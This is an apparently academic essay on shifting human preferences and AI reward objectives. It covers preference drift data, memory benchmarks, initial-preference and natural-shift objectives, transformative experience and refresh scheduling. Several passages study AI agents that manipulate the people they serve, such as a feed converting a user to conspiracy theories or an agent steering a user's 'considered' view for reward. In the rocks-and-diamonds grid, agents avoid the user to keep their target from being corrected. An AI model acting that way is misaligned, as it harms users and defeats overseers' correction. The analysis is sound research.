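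Some people came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a developer should use their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier ones are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons too.

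Two weeks is also far too short to detect slow change. At the yearly stability of 0.98 estimated earlier for Dutch adults' values, the correlation between someone's real values at the start and end of two weeks would fall by less than a tenth of one percent. The changes in this study were faster than that, perhaps because most people have never had to allocate a kidney and were forming their views as they went. The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical choices, so doctors who face such decisions might be steadier.

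### How well do people predict themselves?

A model can't be expected to match someone's answers better than the person does when asked again. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) tests this limit with digital twins, which are language models given one person's past answers and asked to respond as that person would. The best version was 71.72% accurate, which was 87.67% of the roughly 82% accuracy that people achieved when they answered the same questions twice. People's own inconsistency would produce about 18 points of error, compared with the model's 28.

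*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes another study that scored digital twins this way, against people's own consistency over two weeks. Twins based on interviews reached 83% of that consistency on questions from the General Social Survey and 66% in economic games. A developer who compares a frozen model with perfect accuracy, rather than with people's own consistency, will overestimate how much people have changed.

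### What happened to old film ratings?

Recommender systems provide much longer records. In the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films, the ratings drifted over several years. Koren found in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* that giving recent ratings more weight, the obvious response to this drift, didn't help. According to the blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009), predictions improved as the system discounted old ratings less. Old ratings presumably still contained a lot of information about lasting tastes, and discarding them left less data to average out the noise.

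Some of the drift in Netflix ratings had causes other than changing taste. Lecture slides from UC San Diego link a shift in ratings in early 2004 to a change in Netflix's interface. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) adds that a different person may start using an account, that ratings vary with the season and day of the week, and that the recommender affects them. A model frozen in 2003 could have looked out of date a year later even if nobody's taste in films had changed.

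Drift also differs between users. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) let each user's estimated tastes change separately and found that most of the improvement in accuracy came from users whose tastes had drifted. An average rate of drift would be too high for most of the users whose tastes had not.

*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) tested recommenders that update every five minutes, some of them with a fuller update each hour. Compared with regular updates, leaving a model unchanged reduced its AUC by 0.19% to 2.24%. AUC measures how well a model ranks items people will click above items they won't. New items and passing interests are more likely causes of these losses than new values, which can't be the main cause because people's values barely change in so short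 a time.

*Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a filter in Google Discover, a personalised feed, that removes an article when a newer one has replaced it or interest in it has faded. Over a two-year deployment, the filter reduced users' reports of stale content by 54.9%. It would be useful even for a user whose tastes never changed.

### Giving recent preferences more weight

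Developers of language models often train on comparisons collected over a long period and treat them all as equally current. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies without first building a separate reward model. They multiply each pair's contribution to the training by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present, $t$ is when someone compared the replies and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison from the latest step counts in full, one made 20 steps earlier counts for 36% and one made 50 steps earlier counts for 8%.

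The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, simulating preference changes over 100 time steps. The table compares how often the trained models favoured the reply preferred at the end.

| Simulated change | Result of weighting recent data more |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions move gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% accuracy, against about 55% without weighting |
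| One reward model's judgements suddenly replace another's | Up to about 20 points better |
| A score for safety gradually replaces a score for helpfulness | More than 10 points better |

These changes were drastic. The 20-point gain came when the switch happened late and reversed nearly all of the judgements. When the switch reversed 70% of them or fewer, weighting made little difference in that test. None of the experiments involved a real person whose views changed, and a shift from American to Japanese opinion is a poor model of how one American's opinions change with age.

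Discounting old data helped here but not with the Netflix ratings, probably because the simulated change was more severe. Most of the old judgements in the simulation were wrong by the end, while most old film ratings were still informative. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest that weighting suits real changes of mind, while methods designed for noisy data suit random ones. A developer would therefore need to tell the two kinds of change apart to choose a method.

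Later work applies similar ideas to other settings. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) builds decay over time into training for conversations, and *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (2025) does something similar for recommendations.

Weighting makes the target more current on the day of release, but the target can still go out of date afterwards. Son and colleagues compare their released model to one that follows the initial-preference objective, because future users will interact with a model aligned to past preferences.

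### Rising standards

Better evidence of drift in real feedback comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed language models. They can pick the better reply, call it a tie or say both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed.

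Over the whole period, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes from the same user, it rose by 1.90 points a month, so newcomers with higher standards can't explain all of the rise. (The site identified users by their network address, which several people may share.) The rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. They think people's standards rose as AI improved.

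The rankings were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won the same share of votes from month to month, counting only votes in which people picked a winner. A record of which reply someone prefers may therefore stay accurate longer than a record of which replies they find acceptable.

For the initial-preference objective, this kind of drift may be harmless. If a person's rising standards lower the score of every possible reply by $c$ points, each policy's total over $H$ steps falls by $cH$, so the best policy stays the same. The drift matters when the agent must decide whether a reply is good enough to send. An agent using the 2023 standard would send replies that the same person would reject in 2024.

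### Do assistants notice that someone has changed?

An assistant with long-term memory can look for signs of change in later conversations instead of relying on its first record. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models do this. One simulated user likes philosophical discussion through probing questions, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never tells the assistant. The model later has to choose the reply she would now prefer from five options, one of which matches her old preference.

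To decide how often simulated users should change their preferences, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that they thought a planned experience, such as a trip, might affect. They did this before the experience and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. These preferences changed much faster than basic values do from year to year, but they were everyday preferences that participants had picked because they might change, and some of the movement must be noise.

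The full test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. *STALE*, the benchmark of conflicting memories described earlier, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) test related abilities. Their scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differ.

| Test | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all questions | Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 | 52.8% |
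| Li and colleagues, 200 questions about changed preferences | Gemini 4 | 63.5% |
| The same 200 questions | GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% |
| *STALE* | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without added memory software | 55.2% |
| *STALE* | GPT-5.4 | 15.7% |
| *PersonaMem-v3*, test of changing preferences | GPT-5.5 with written memories | 79.9% |

Low scores don't always mean that a model relied on an old preference. In the main test by Li and colleagues, the 25 models were on average only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that five models got wrong without the conversation history. Still, all 25 models chose the outdated option more often than they would have if their wrong answers had been spread evenly across the wrong options.

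GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 had the information about the life event but often failed to infer what it meant for the user's preferences. They did no better on the 200 questions when they received only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change then raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4's by 11.

An assistant may not always be right to make this inference. When three people read 60 of the life events, at least two chose the intended new preference for 87% of the events, and all three chose it for 70%. Someone who becomes a chief executive may still enjoy philosophical discussion, and may resent an assistant that assumes otherwise.

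Memory software that accepts changes quickly more often records changes that didn't happen. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) used simulated conversations to test how systems handle real changes of mind, as well as sarcasm, typos and weak evidence. A system that favoured recent statements followed 85.7% of the real changes, but also stored 41.2% of the misleading remarks as new preferences. The paper's own system followed 83.5% of the changes and stored 8.9% of the misleading remarks. It requires repeated evidence before overwriting a lasting preference and can ask the user when it is unsure.

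### When the situation is new

Sometimes an old preference is still accurate but no longer fits the circumstances. In an example from *STALE*, a user says they enjoy cycling to work and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that still plans a bicycle commute is using a stale memory, though the user may still enjoy cycling as much as before.

In theory, the initial-preference objective should handle this. The broken leg is part of the state $s_t$, and the starting reward function $R_{\theta_0}$ scores actions in every state, so it would already give cycling with a broken leg a low score. But a real record contains only a sample of situations, and the developer has to hope that the model extends it sensibly to the rest.

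Models struggle with this. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 69% of the outdated memories in *STALE* that required this kind of indirect reasoning when asked about them directly, but rejected the outdated assumption only 14% of the time when a question relied on it. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used digital twins to predict people's answers during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that telling the models the date or recent events barely changed their accuracy. For one model, accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever they added.

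Assistants can also apply a preference too widely. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that keeping preferences in files helped assistants choose suitable settings but also led them to apply those preferences in the wrong contexts. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who wants short answers in a quick daily meeting but detailed ones in a design review. The assistant should limit the new preference to the meeting and keep the old one for everything else. Their system did this in 71% of such cases, compared with 4% for a system that replaced old preferences with new ones.

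## Can a fixed target make room for genuine growth?

People's preferences also change when they recover from an illness, learn something important or grow up. The initial-preference objective treats these changes the same way as the effects of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues therefore object that it doesn't allow for "progress".

Their example is the therapy chatbot that a developer trained on Charlie's early preferences. Suppose Charlie is at first convinced that his harsh view of himself is right. He scores a conversation +2 if the chatbot agrees with him and −1 if it challenges him (these numbers are invented). Over fifty conversations, always agreeing earns 100 points and always challenging him earns −50, so the chatbot should always agree to maximize its score. If Charlie recovers after twenty conversations with his friends' help, he may come to hate that agreement. But the scoring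 still follows his early preferences, so the chatbot continues to earn 2 points each time it tells him he was right to despise himself.

One possible repair is to score each conversation by the preferences Charlie would have had by then without the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

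This objective weights each possible preference state by its probability under the inaction baseline. If Charlie would have recovered at the same point without the chatbot, the chatbot agrees with him in the first twenty conversations and challenges him in the other thirty. If he would never have recovered alone, it agrees with him in all fifty, even though people who can't recover alone most need a therapist. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that this objective doesn't aim to help people improve more than they would have anyway.

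A defender of the initial-preference objective could argue that the developer's record of Charlie's initial preferences was incomplete. Charlie presumably started using a therapy chatbot because he wanted to feel better. If the record included that wish, challenging him could score well from the first day.

### When the change is only new information

The defender can also argue that much apparent change in preferences is really a change in beliefs. Suppose Alice rates an action $a$ by how likely it is to lead to each outcome $o$ and how much she wants that outcome:

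$$\text{rating}(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

A person might drink fruit juice every morning because she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is good for her. If $u$, which describes what she wants, gives +1 to a drink that is good for her and −1 to one that is bad for her, she rates juice at 0.8. Then she reads about the sugar in it and lowers the chance to 20%, so her rating falls to −0.6. Because $u$ has not changed, a record of it would still be right even though a record of her earlier ratings would now be wrong.

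Carroll and colleagues suggest that an objective could score events as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This would help Charlie if his trouble is a factual mistake. For example, if he wants company but avoids his friends because he wrongly thinks they dislike him, the chatbot would have a reason to correct him. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, students' preferences about education changed when they gave up inaccurate folk theories.

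This reply works only if a developer can separate beliefs from wants, and current techniques can't do that reliably. Carroll and colleagues mention that a program could infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose, since the same moves fit either a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. They also cite work showing that learning people's biases is impossible in general, so the developer has to assume something about how people go wrong.

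A defender of a fixed target could go further and say that a person's ultimate values never change, and that their other preferences are opinions about how to satisfy those values. This is hard to disprove, but it leaves the developer with a target such as "live well", which is too vague for scoring a specific choice, such as what to eat for breakfast.

### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

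Some information is available only to people who have already changed. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines Dracula offering someone the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends who accepted say they love it, but also that nobody can understand its value beforehand. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something that only the experience can teach and also changes what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

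This is a problem for any record of starting preferences, because the agent will also use that record to score life as a parent. A reward model will produce a score for that life whether or not the person had any basis for an opinion. If Paul is right, the score is a guess, and the agent would pursue or avoid parenthood for years because of it.

An agent with data about millions of parents might predict how Alice would feel about parenthood better than Alice could. Paul accepts that such evidence is worth having, but thinks it can't tell someone what the experience would be like for them. Even a perfect prediction of how the later Alice would rate her life wouldn't be enough, because the initial-preference objective requires the rating of the Alice who hasn't had a child.

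The developer also can't simply trust people who have been through the change. Paul points out that Dracula's bite may have twisted the vampires' desires, in which case their enthusiasm is a result of the change and not evidence in its favour.

*Big Decisions* (2006), an essay by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, compares the theory of rational choice to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. She thinks the theory likewise suits middle-sized decisions, while decisions that transform a person may need separate treatment.

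A developer might have the agent stop and ask before any transformative decision, but many transformations have no obvious starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, which can change a person little by little. Having coffee with a new acquaintance isn't transformative, and it is hard to say which later meeting is.

### Giving every self some weight

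Choosing between the earlier and the later person may be a mistake. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, argues that people should decide on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, by taking a weighted average of how much each self values a whole life. The paper is about governments nudging people, which means steering their choices without removing options. Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate if the person's weighted average favours it both before and after it happens.

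The paper gives two versions of a decision about adopting a child. In both, someone who doesn't adopt keeps their earlier values.

| Case | Who judges | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | The person before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | The person after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | The person before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | The person after adopting | 8 | 12 |

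Suppose the person gives their present self three times as much weight as their future self. Parenthood is then worth

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 128 = 38 \qquad\qquad \tfrac{3}{4}\times 128 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 12 = 99$$

in the happy and unhappy cases. Staying childless is worth 12 and 120, so the happy parent should adopt and the unhappy one should not. An agent scored only by starting preferences would do the opposite in both cases. It would steer the first person away from a life they would have loved, because 12 is more than 8, and push the second into a life they would hardly value, because 128 is more than 120.

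With these numbers, any weight below about 93% on the earlier self gives Pettigrew's answer in both cases, but the initial-preference objective puts 100% on the earlier self.

The unhappy parent also shows why it isn't enough to ask people which option they prefer before and after a choice. The parent wants a child before adopting and, since 12 is more than 8, is glad afterwards to have adopted. Someone who checked only these preferences would approve of the adoption both times and miss the collapse in how much the parent values their life.

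But averaging is open to a familiar abuse, because an agent that can shape the later self could produce one that gives very high ratings. Suppose we apply the same weights to Bob, who rates conspiracy theories −100 in his natural state and +100 once influenced. Converting him is worth −50 and leaving him alone is worth 10, so leaving him alone is the better option. If influenced Bob gave +400 instead, converting him would be worth 25 and would become the better option. Pettigrew lets people ignore a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, which might still protect Bob, but many harmful changes don't produce values that extreme.

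Pettigrew admits that the weights are hard to discover and that people often haven't settled on any. Someone who has never thought about how much their retired self should count has no weight for a developer to record.

### A wish to follow one's later judgement

The defender can also reply that people may want, at the start, to be served by their later, considered judgement. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with his friends would be a waste of time. He would still like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and expects he would if he spent more time with her. An agent that recorded only his taste for serious conversation would keep him away from Gail, but if it also recorded his wish to change, it would arrange for them to meet.

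This reply lets a fixed target accommodate people who want to grow, including Charlie if he wants the chatbot to help him think differently. But the basic model can't directly represent such a wish, because its reward functions don't score changes in preferences.

A developer could partly avoid the problem by treating what people say as part of the state of the world. Charlie's starting preferences could then include the instruction "if I disagree with this after thinking it over, do what I say then". That is a rule about states and actions, so the model can represent it.

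But the agent's score now depends on what Charlie says later, and the agent can influence that. Suppose they have ten conversations, and the agent earns one point for each conversation in which it acts on his considered view. If it spends three of them helping him think, while he has no settled view to act on, it can earn 7 points. If it immediately convinces him that his first opinion was his considered one, it can earn all 10. The more the starting preferences leave to the person's later judgment, the less they protect him from the agent's influence.

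The word "considered" is supposed to prevent this, but someone has to define it. Philosophers have proposed asking what a person would want if they were calm, impartial and fully informed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such a state. A developer would therefore have to predict the opinions of a person who never existed, and could never check the predictions.

If the person defines genuine growth at the start instead, that definition may contain the fault that needed correcting. A committed conspiracy theorist could sincerely ask the agent to follow his considered judgement, yet count any later doubt as proof that someone had manipulated him.

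People's wishes about their own preferences can change too. Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring, and was happy. Before the child, he didn't want the preferences he would later have, but afterwards he approved of them. *Big Decisions* asks who is in a position to say whether he chose correctly. According to a University of Bristol summary of Pettigrew's research, Pettigrew rejects the appeal to such second-order values as a solution.

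### Growth and damage with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers cannot, in general, tell from the rewards which changes in a person's preferences are growth. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise, which would energise her.

| Who judges | Trainer does nothing | Trainer nudges Diana |
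|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | +10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | +100 |

These numbers are the same as in Bob's example. The odds of moving between preference states are also the same, since a nudge always leaves Diana energised and doing nothing always leaves her tired. The two problems differ only in the names of the states and actions.

Any rule that uses only the mathematics must therefore treat Diana and Bob alike. Over three steps, under the real-time objective, the trainer nudges Diana and the feed converts Bob. The initial-preference objective leaves both of them alone if they start in the state shown in the first row of their tables. For someone who thinks Diana should be nudged and Bob should be left alone, every rule that uses only the mathematics gets one of them wrong.

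This conclusion depends on the two cases having opposite answers, which Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument but are not sure of. They rate leaving tired Diana alone as more or less acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. Perhaps she needs a rest, and the trainer should respect her refusal.

Pettigrew discusses two cases that differ more clearly. Someone who is comfortable on the sofa on a winter night goes for a run anyway, because they will be glad they did. That seems reasonable. Deborah has a virus that would probably give any child she conceived now an aggressive cancer around age forty. If she waited three months, the risk would be gone. Once she had a child, she would love that child and would not swap them for another, so she would be glad she hadn't waited. Almost nobody would accept that as a reason to conceive now, although it has the same form as the runner's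 reason.

The defender could answer that the record of Diana's preferences must be incomplete. If the developer had asked her more questions, tired Diana might have admitted that she usually enjoys exercise once she starts, and her −100 might have become −5. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on missing information, but doubt that a developer could obtain everything relevant and express it as rewards. Their doubt seems right for an assistant that deals with every part of someone's life. The argument shows that telling growth from damage requires knowing more than how much each version of the person likes each action, not that it is impossible.

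### Judging how the change came about

The missing information may be the process that produced the change. The researcher Nora Ammann defends this view in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which argues that AI systems should not change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate change. The initial-preference objective imperfectly addresses the first danger and makes the second worse.

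Ammann illustrates the distinction with people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it so dull that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely until he comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so any objection to Elsa's case must be to how she acquired it. Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how far each person directed the process and could have stopped it or changed its course.

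Daniel's case is an example of what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. Callard argues that a person can rationally work towards a value they don't yet have, guided by a partial sense of why it might be worth having. A fixed record is a poor guide for an agent trying to help with this. If it contains only Daniel's ratings of the music he has heard, the agent will stop playing jazz. If it also contains his suspicion that he is missing something, the agent has a reason to take him to concerts, but it can't tell from the record whether he is getting any closer to appreciating them. Judging that requires an understanding of jazz that Daniel doesn't yet have.

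Writing a value down can make growth harder. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that explicit measures such as school grades lead people to focus on what is measured. Students and teachers may then overlook things like curiosity, and so never notice that the measure left them out. An assistant that served a written record of Alice's tastes very efficiently could have the same effect on her, even if it gained nothing from keeping her the same. The worry is plausible, but the argument relies on examples, not experiments.

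Self-direction doesn't settle every case, as Ammann acknowledges. Someone who develops a passion for jazz because a recommender kept showing them videos about it falls somewhere between Daniel and Elsa. Children don't direct most of their own education, and Charlie may be in no condition to direct his therapy. The freedom to stop is also weak protection against an agent that can persuade someone not to want to stop.

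### Limiting influence instead of fixing the target

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for ways to capture how people's values change through growth, reflection and deliberation. Kanwal and Tran agree with the aim but complain that the proposal lacks a mechanism. Their framework, Constructive Alignment, would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to limits on how the system may change that person. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to goals, commitments and abstract values, and treat beliefs separately.

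| Constraint | What it limits | What developers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's layers of preference, as when working for the family's income leaves no time for the family | How to measure conflict and how much to tolerate |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction when they look back at the end | When the end is, and which alternatives count |
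| Bounded influence | The distance between the person's preferences and a baseline | The baseline, the measure of distance and the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that affect what the person wants | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The loss of future options when the system is unsure what the person wants | How to measure those options, since Kanwal and Tran give no formula |

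The third constraint is the most precise. At each step, it measures the distance $d$ between the person's expected preference state under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

$B$ is a budget for total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step.

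Suppose Charlie's preference state is 0 while he endorses his self-criticism and 1 once he has recovered, and the chatbot helps him recover after ten of his fifty conversations. If he would otherwise have recovered after twenty, his state differs from the baseline for ten conversations, so the chatbot uses 10 units of its budget. If he would never have recovered otherwise, the chatbot uses 40 units, because help that makes more difference uses more of the budget.

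The cap has a similar problem. Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment. With a cap of 0.5, the chatbot could never bring Charlie to a full recovery that he wouldn't have reached without it, however slowly it went. The formula also compares averages, so a policy that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could leave their expected preferences unchanged and not count against the cap at all.

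A different baseline would change these results. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. If the baseline for Charlie were a good human therapist who would also have helped him recover after ten conversations, the chatbot would use no budget. But choosing that baseline means deciding in advance that Charlie ought to recover.

The framework can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because it uses information that their reward tables leave out. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, so the fourth constraint would rule them out, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. That constraint wouldn't distinguish Daniel's case from Elsa's, since loving jazz isn't a factual error. Reflective endorsement might not help either, because by the end Elsa may approve of everything the cult did.

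Kanwal and Tran offer the framework as a sketch and haven't built or tested a system that follows it. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when a person is already on a path that involves addiction, violence or discrimination, since leaving that person alone could do more harm than changing them. They also say that no formalism of this kind can determine which changes are improvements until someone commits to an answer.

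## When should preferences be recorded, and how often recorded again?

A developer who can't say in advance which changes count as growth still has to choose when to record a person's preferences (the anchor time), and can record them again later (a refresh). Alice's anchor time was the day her health problems led her to ask for help. She might have asked only for recipes a week earlier, or for takeaway menus a year later. The formula for the initial-preference objective is the same in all three cases, so the preferences the agent is held to depend on the date they were recorded.

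### Choosing the anchor time

If the developer records Alice's preferences before she has any contact with the system, the agent can't have shaped the record. But she knows little then about what she is asking for. Someone who has never used such an assistant can't easily say how much nagging she would put up with. People in the kidney allocation study may have been working out their priorities as they answered, and a first-day record would capture similarly half-formed views.

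After a few months of use, she could give better-informed answers, but the assistant may have changed her by then. If it had soothed her worries, as in Carroll and colleagues' story, the developer would record the result of that influence and use it to judge everything the assistant did afterwards. As a precaution, the developer could run the trial period with an agent that looks only one step ahead, since it can't plan to benefit from her later reactions. It could still change her as a side effect, as the clickbait recommender did to its user at the first step.

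Recording preferences when a person is calm protects them from the influence of cravings and bad moods. The team helping Jessica with her self-binding directive paused for this reason when her mood dropped. Calm is harder to define for Diana, who wants her trainer to leave her alone when she is tired and push her when she is energised. Calm is also only one quality of the ideal judge that philosophers imagine. Carroll and colleagues note that Firth thought such a judge would have to be omniscient. A developer can wait for someone to calm down but can do little else to meet this ideal.

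It may be more practical to ask on several ordinary days. In the Dutch survey of values, a single record had an estimated correlation of 0.74 with the person's real value on the same day. If the errors on different days are unrelated, averaging three records would raise the correlation to about 0.88.

The developer could also record what the person wants at the start of each new task, much as ordinary chatbots do with each message. The record then stays recent, so nobody is held to wishes they gave up years ago. But Ulysses' plea to be untied and Alice's order for fast food would both count as new tasks, so this approach doesn't help people who want to bind themselves. It also does little about gradual change, because each task starts from preferences that earlier tasks may have shaped.

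A developer can use preferences recorded at different times for different decisions. Alice's standing instructions about her health could come from a calm day before she started using the assistant, while the choice between soup and salad could depend on what she says at dinner. Someone then has to decide which record takes priority when they conflict, which is the same problem her fast-food order raised.

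### A simple model of refreshing

The following model is invented for illustration. Suppose a new record is accurate at first, and the share of decisions that the agent misjudges then grows by $d$ a year. If the developer refreshes the record every $T$ years, that share climbs from 0 to $dT$ each time, so it averages $dT/2$. Each refresh also has a cost $c$, mostly the person's time and irritation, which comes to $c/T$ a year:

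$$\text{average yearly cost} = \frac{dT}{2} + \frac{c}{T}, \qquad \text{lowest at } T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{d}}$$

A value of $c = 0.01$ means that one refresh is as bad as misjudging 1% of a year's decisions. With this value and $d = 0.08$, the best interval between refreshes is half a year.

| Time between refreshes | Cost of misjudged decisions | Cost of refreshing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3% | 12% | 12.3% |
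| 3 months | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 6 months | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 1 year | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 years | 20% | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The developer doesn't need to get the interval exactly right, since refreshing twice or half as often as the ideal raises the total only from 4% to 5%. The rate of change matters more. A preference that goes out of date at 0.5% a year needs refreshing every two years, while a preference that goes out of date at 32% a year needs refreshing every three months. So it would make sense to ask about everyday tastes much more often than about basic values.

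If every record also contains some error from the start, that error adds the same amount to the total at any interval, so it doesn't change the best one. In the invented example, Alice's model got 18% of familiar questions wrong on the first day and 22% a year later, so $d$ is 0.04 and the best interval is about eight and a half months. On that schedule, the model would still get about 19% of questions wrong on average. Asking more questions at each refresh would help her more than refreshing more often.

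The model also assumes that people's preferences change steadily. If they change in bursts, perhaps after an illness or a new job, the developer may do better to record them again after such events than on a fixed schedule.

### When the agent has shaped the answer

A more serious flaw is that $d$ describes someone who changes independently of the agent. Suppose an agent keeps showing influenced Bob conspiracy theories. At every refresh he asks for more, which is what the agent has been giving him, so the developer finds no misjudged decisions and estimates $d$ at zero. As $d$ approaches zero, the best interval $\sqrt{2c/d}$ grows without limit. The developer would conclude from evidence the agent produced that there is no need to ask Bob again.

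Carroll and colleagues argue that periodically retraining the reward model may not fix reward lock-in, because a person whose preferences are locked in may keep expressing the same ones. Recording preferences again therefore works best for changes the agent didn't cause.

One partial remedy is to switch the agent off before recording preferences again. Bob recovers after one step without exposure, so a break of one step would let the developer record his natural preferences. Real people may need longer. In the pilot of covert persuasion about social media, the shift in attitudes was undetectable in the final survey, nine weeks after the hidden instructions ended. A two-month break would be hard on someone who relies on the assistant, and some changes would outlast the break.

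### An agent that plans for the refresh

A scheduled refresh also gives the agent something new to plan for. It judges the future by the present record, but its later actions will follow the next one. This creates another path by which influencing the person could pay:

$$\text{action now} \to \text{next record} \to \text{later actions} \to \text{later states} \to \text{score by the present record}$$

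Everitt and colleagues study this problem in their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the program mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user. Under this mistaken target, each rock in the goal area earns 1 point per step and each diamond loses 1. If the agent visits the user, it will later replace its rocks with diamonds, and each swap lowers its score under the mistaken target by 2 points per step.

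Everitt and colleagues call an agent "TI-considering" if it takes into account time-inconsistency (TI), the conflict between what it aims at now and what it will do later. Such an agent avoids the user, leaves the tiles that alter its target alone, and gathers rocks. Parfit's young Russian reasoned in a similar way when he tried to stop his older self from acting on different ideals.

A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its present target will guide all its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid a user who might correct that target. Once the user corrects the target, the agent gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

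The result for the TI-ignoring agent depends on the two conditions described earlier, that the target is private and that rewards are state-based. For the TI-considering agent, Everitt and colleagues add a third condition, that the target provides no information about how the world will behave. Under all three conditions, this agent's only possible reason to influence its target is to preserve it. Without the third, it might interfere with the target just to learn from the user's reaction.

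People rarely meet the third condition, because what Alice says she wants is good evidence of what she will do next. They usually don't meet the private condition either. So even an agent that ignores refreshes can have a reason to change the person it serves, as Charlie's agent did when it frightened him into drinking more water.

An agent that ignores refreshes is also wasteful. In the grid, it may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then many more removing them to make room for diamonds. Such an assistant might pay for a year of meal deliveries the day before a refresh, even if Alice had been hinting for weeks that she wanted to cook. An assistant that planned for the refresh would avoid the waste, but it might do so by talking her out of cooking.

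Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the target from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. For an assistant that serves someone for years, letting the user change it seems more important. A developer could also make this choice without realising it when picking a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard ones, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA learns from what the agent actually does next, and some versions of it may naturally plan for a change of target. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will make the best choices from then on, so it may naturally ignore the change.

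### Refreshing at every step

If the developer refreshes the record at every step, the TI-ignoring agent becomes one that Carroll and colleagues describe in an appendix on replanning. At each time $t$, it finds the best plan for the next $H$ steps as judged by the person's preferences at that moment:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}, s_{t+k+1})\right]$$

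The agent takes the first action in the plan, then plans again with $\theta_{t+1}$. This differs from the real-time objective because the agent never counts the rewards that a changed person would give. The table compares its behaviour with that of an agent that keeps its first record.

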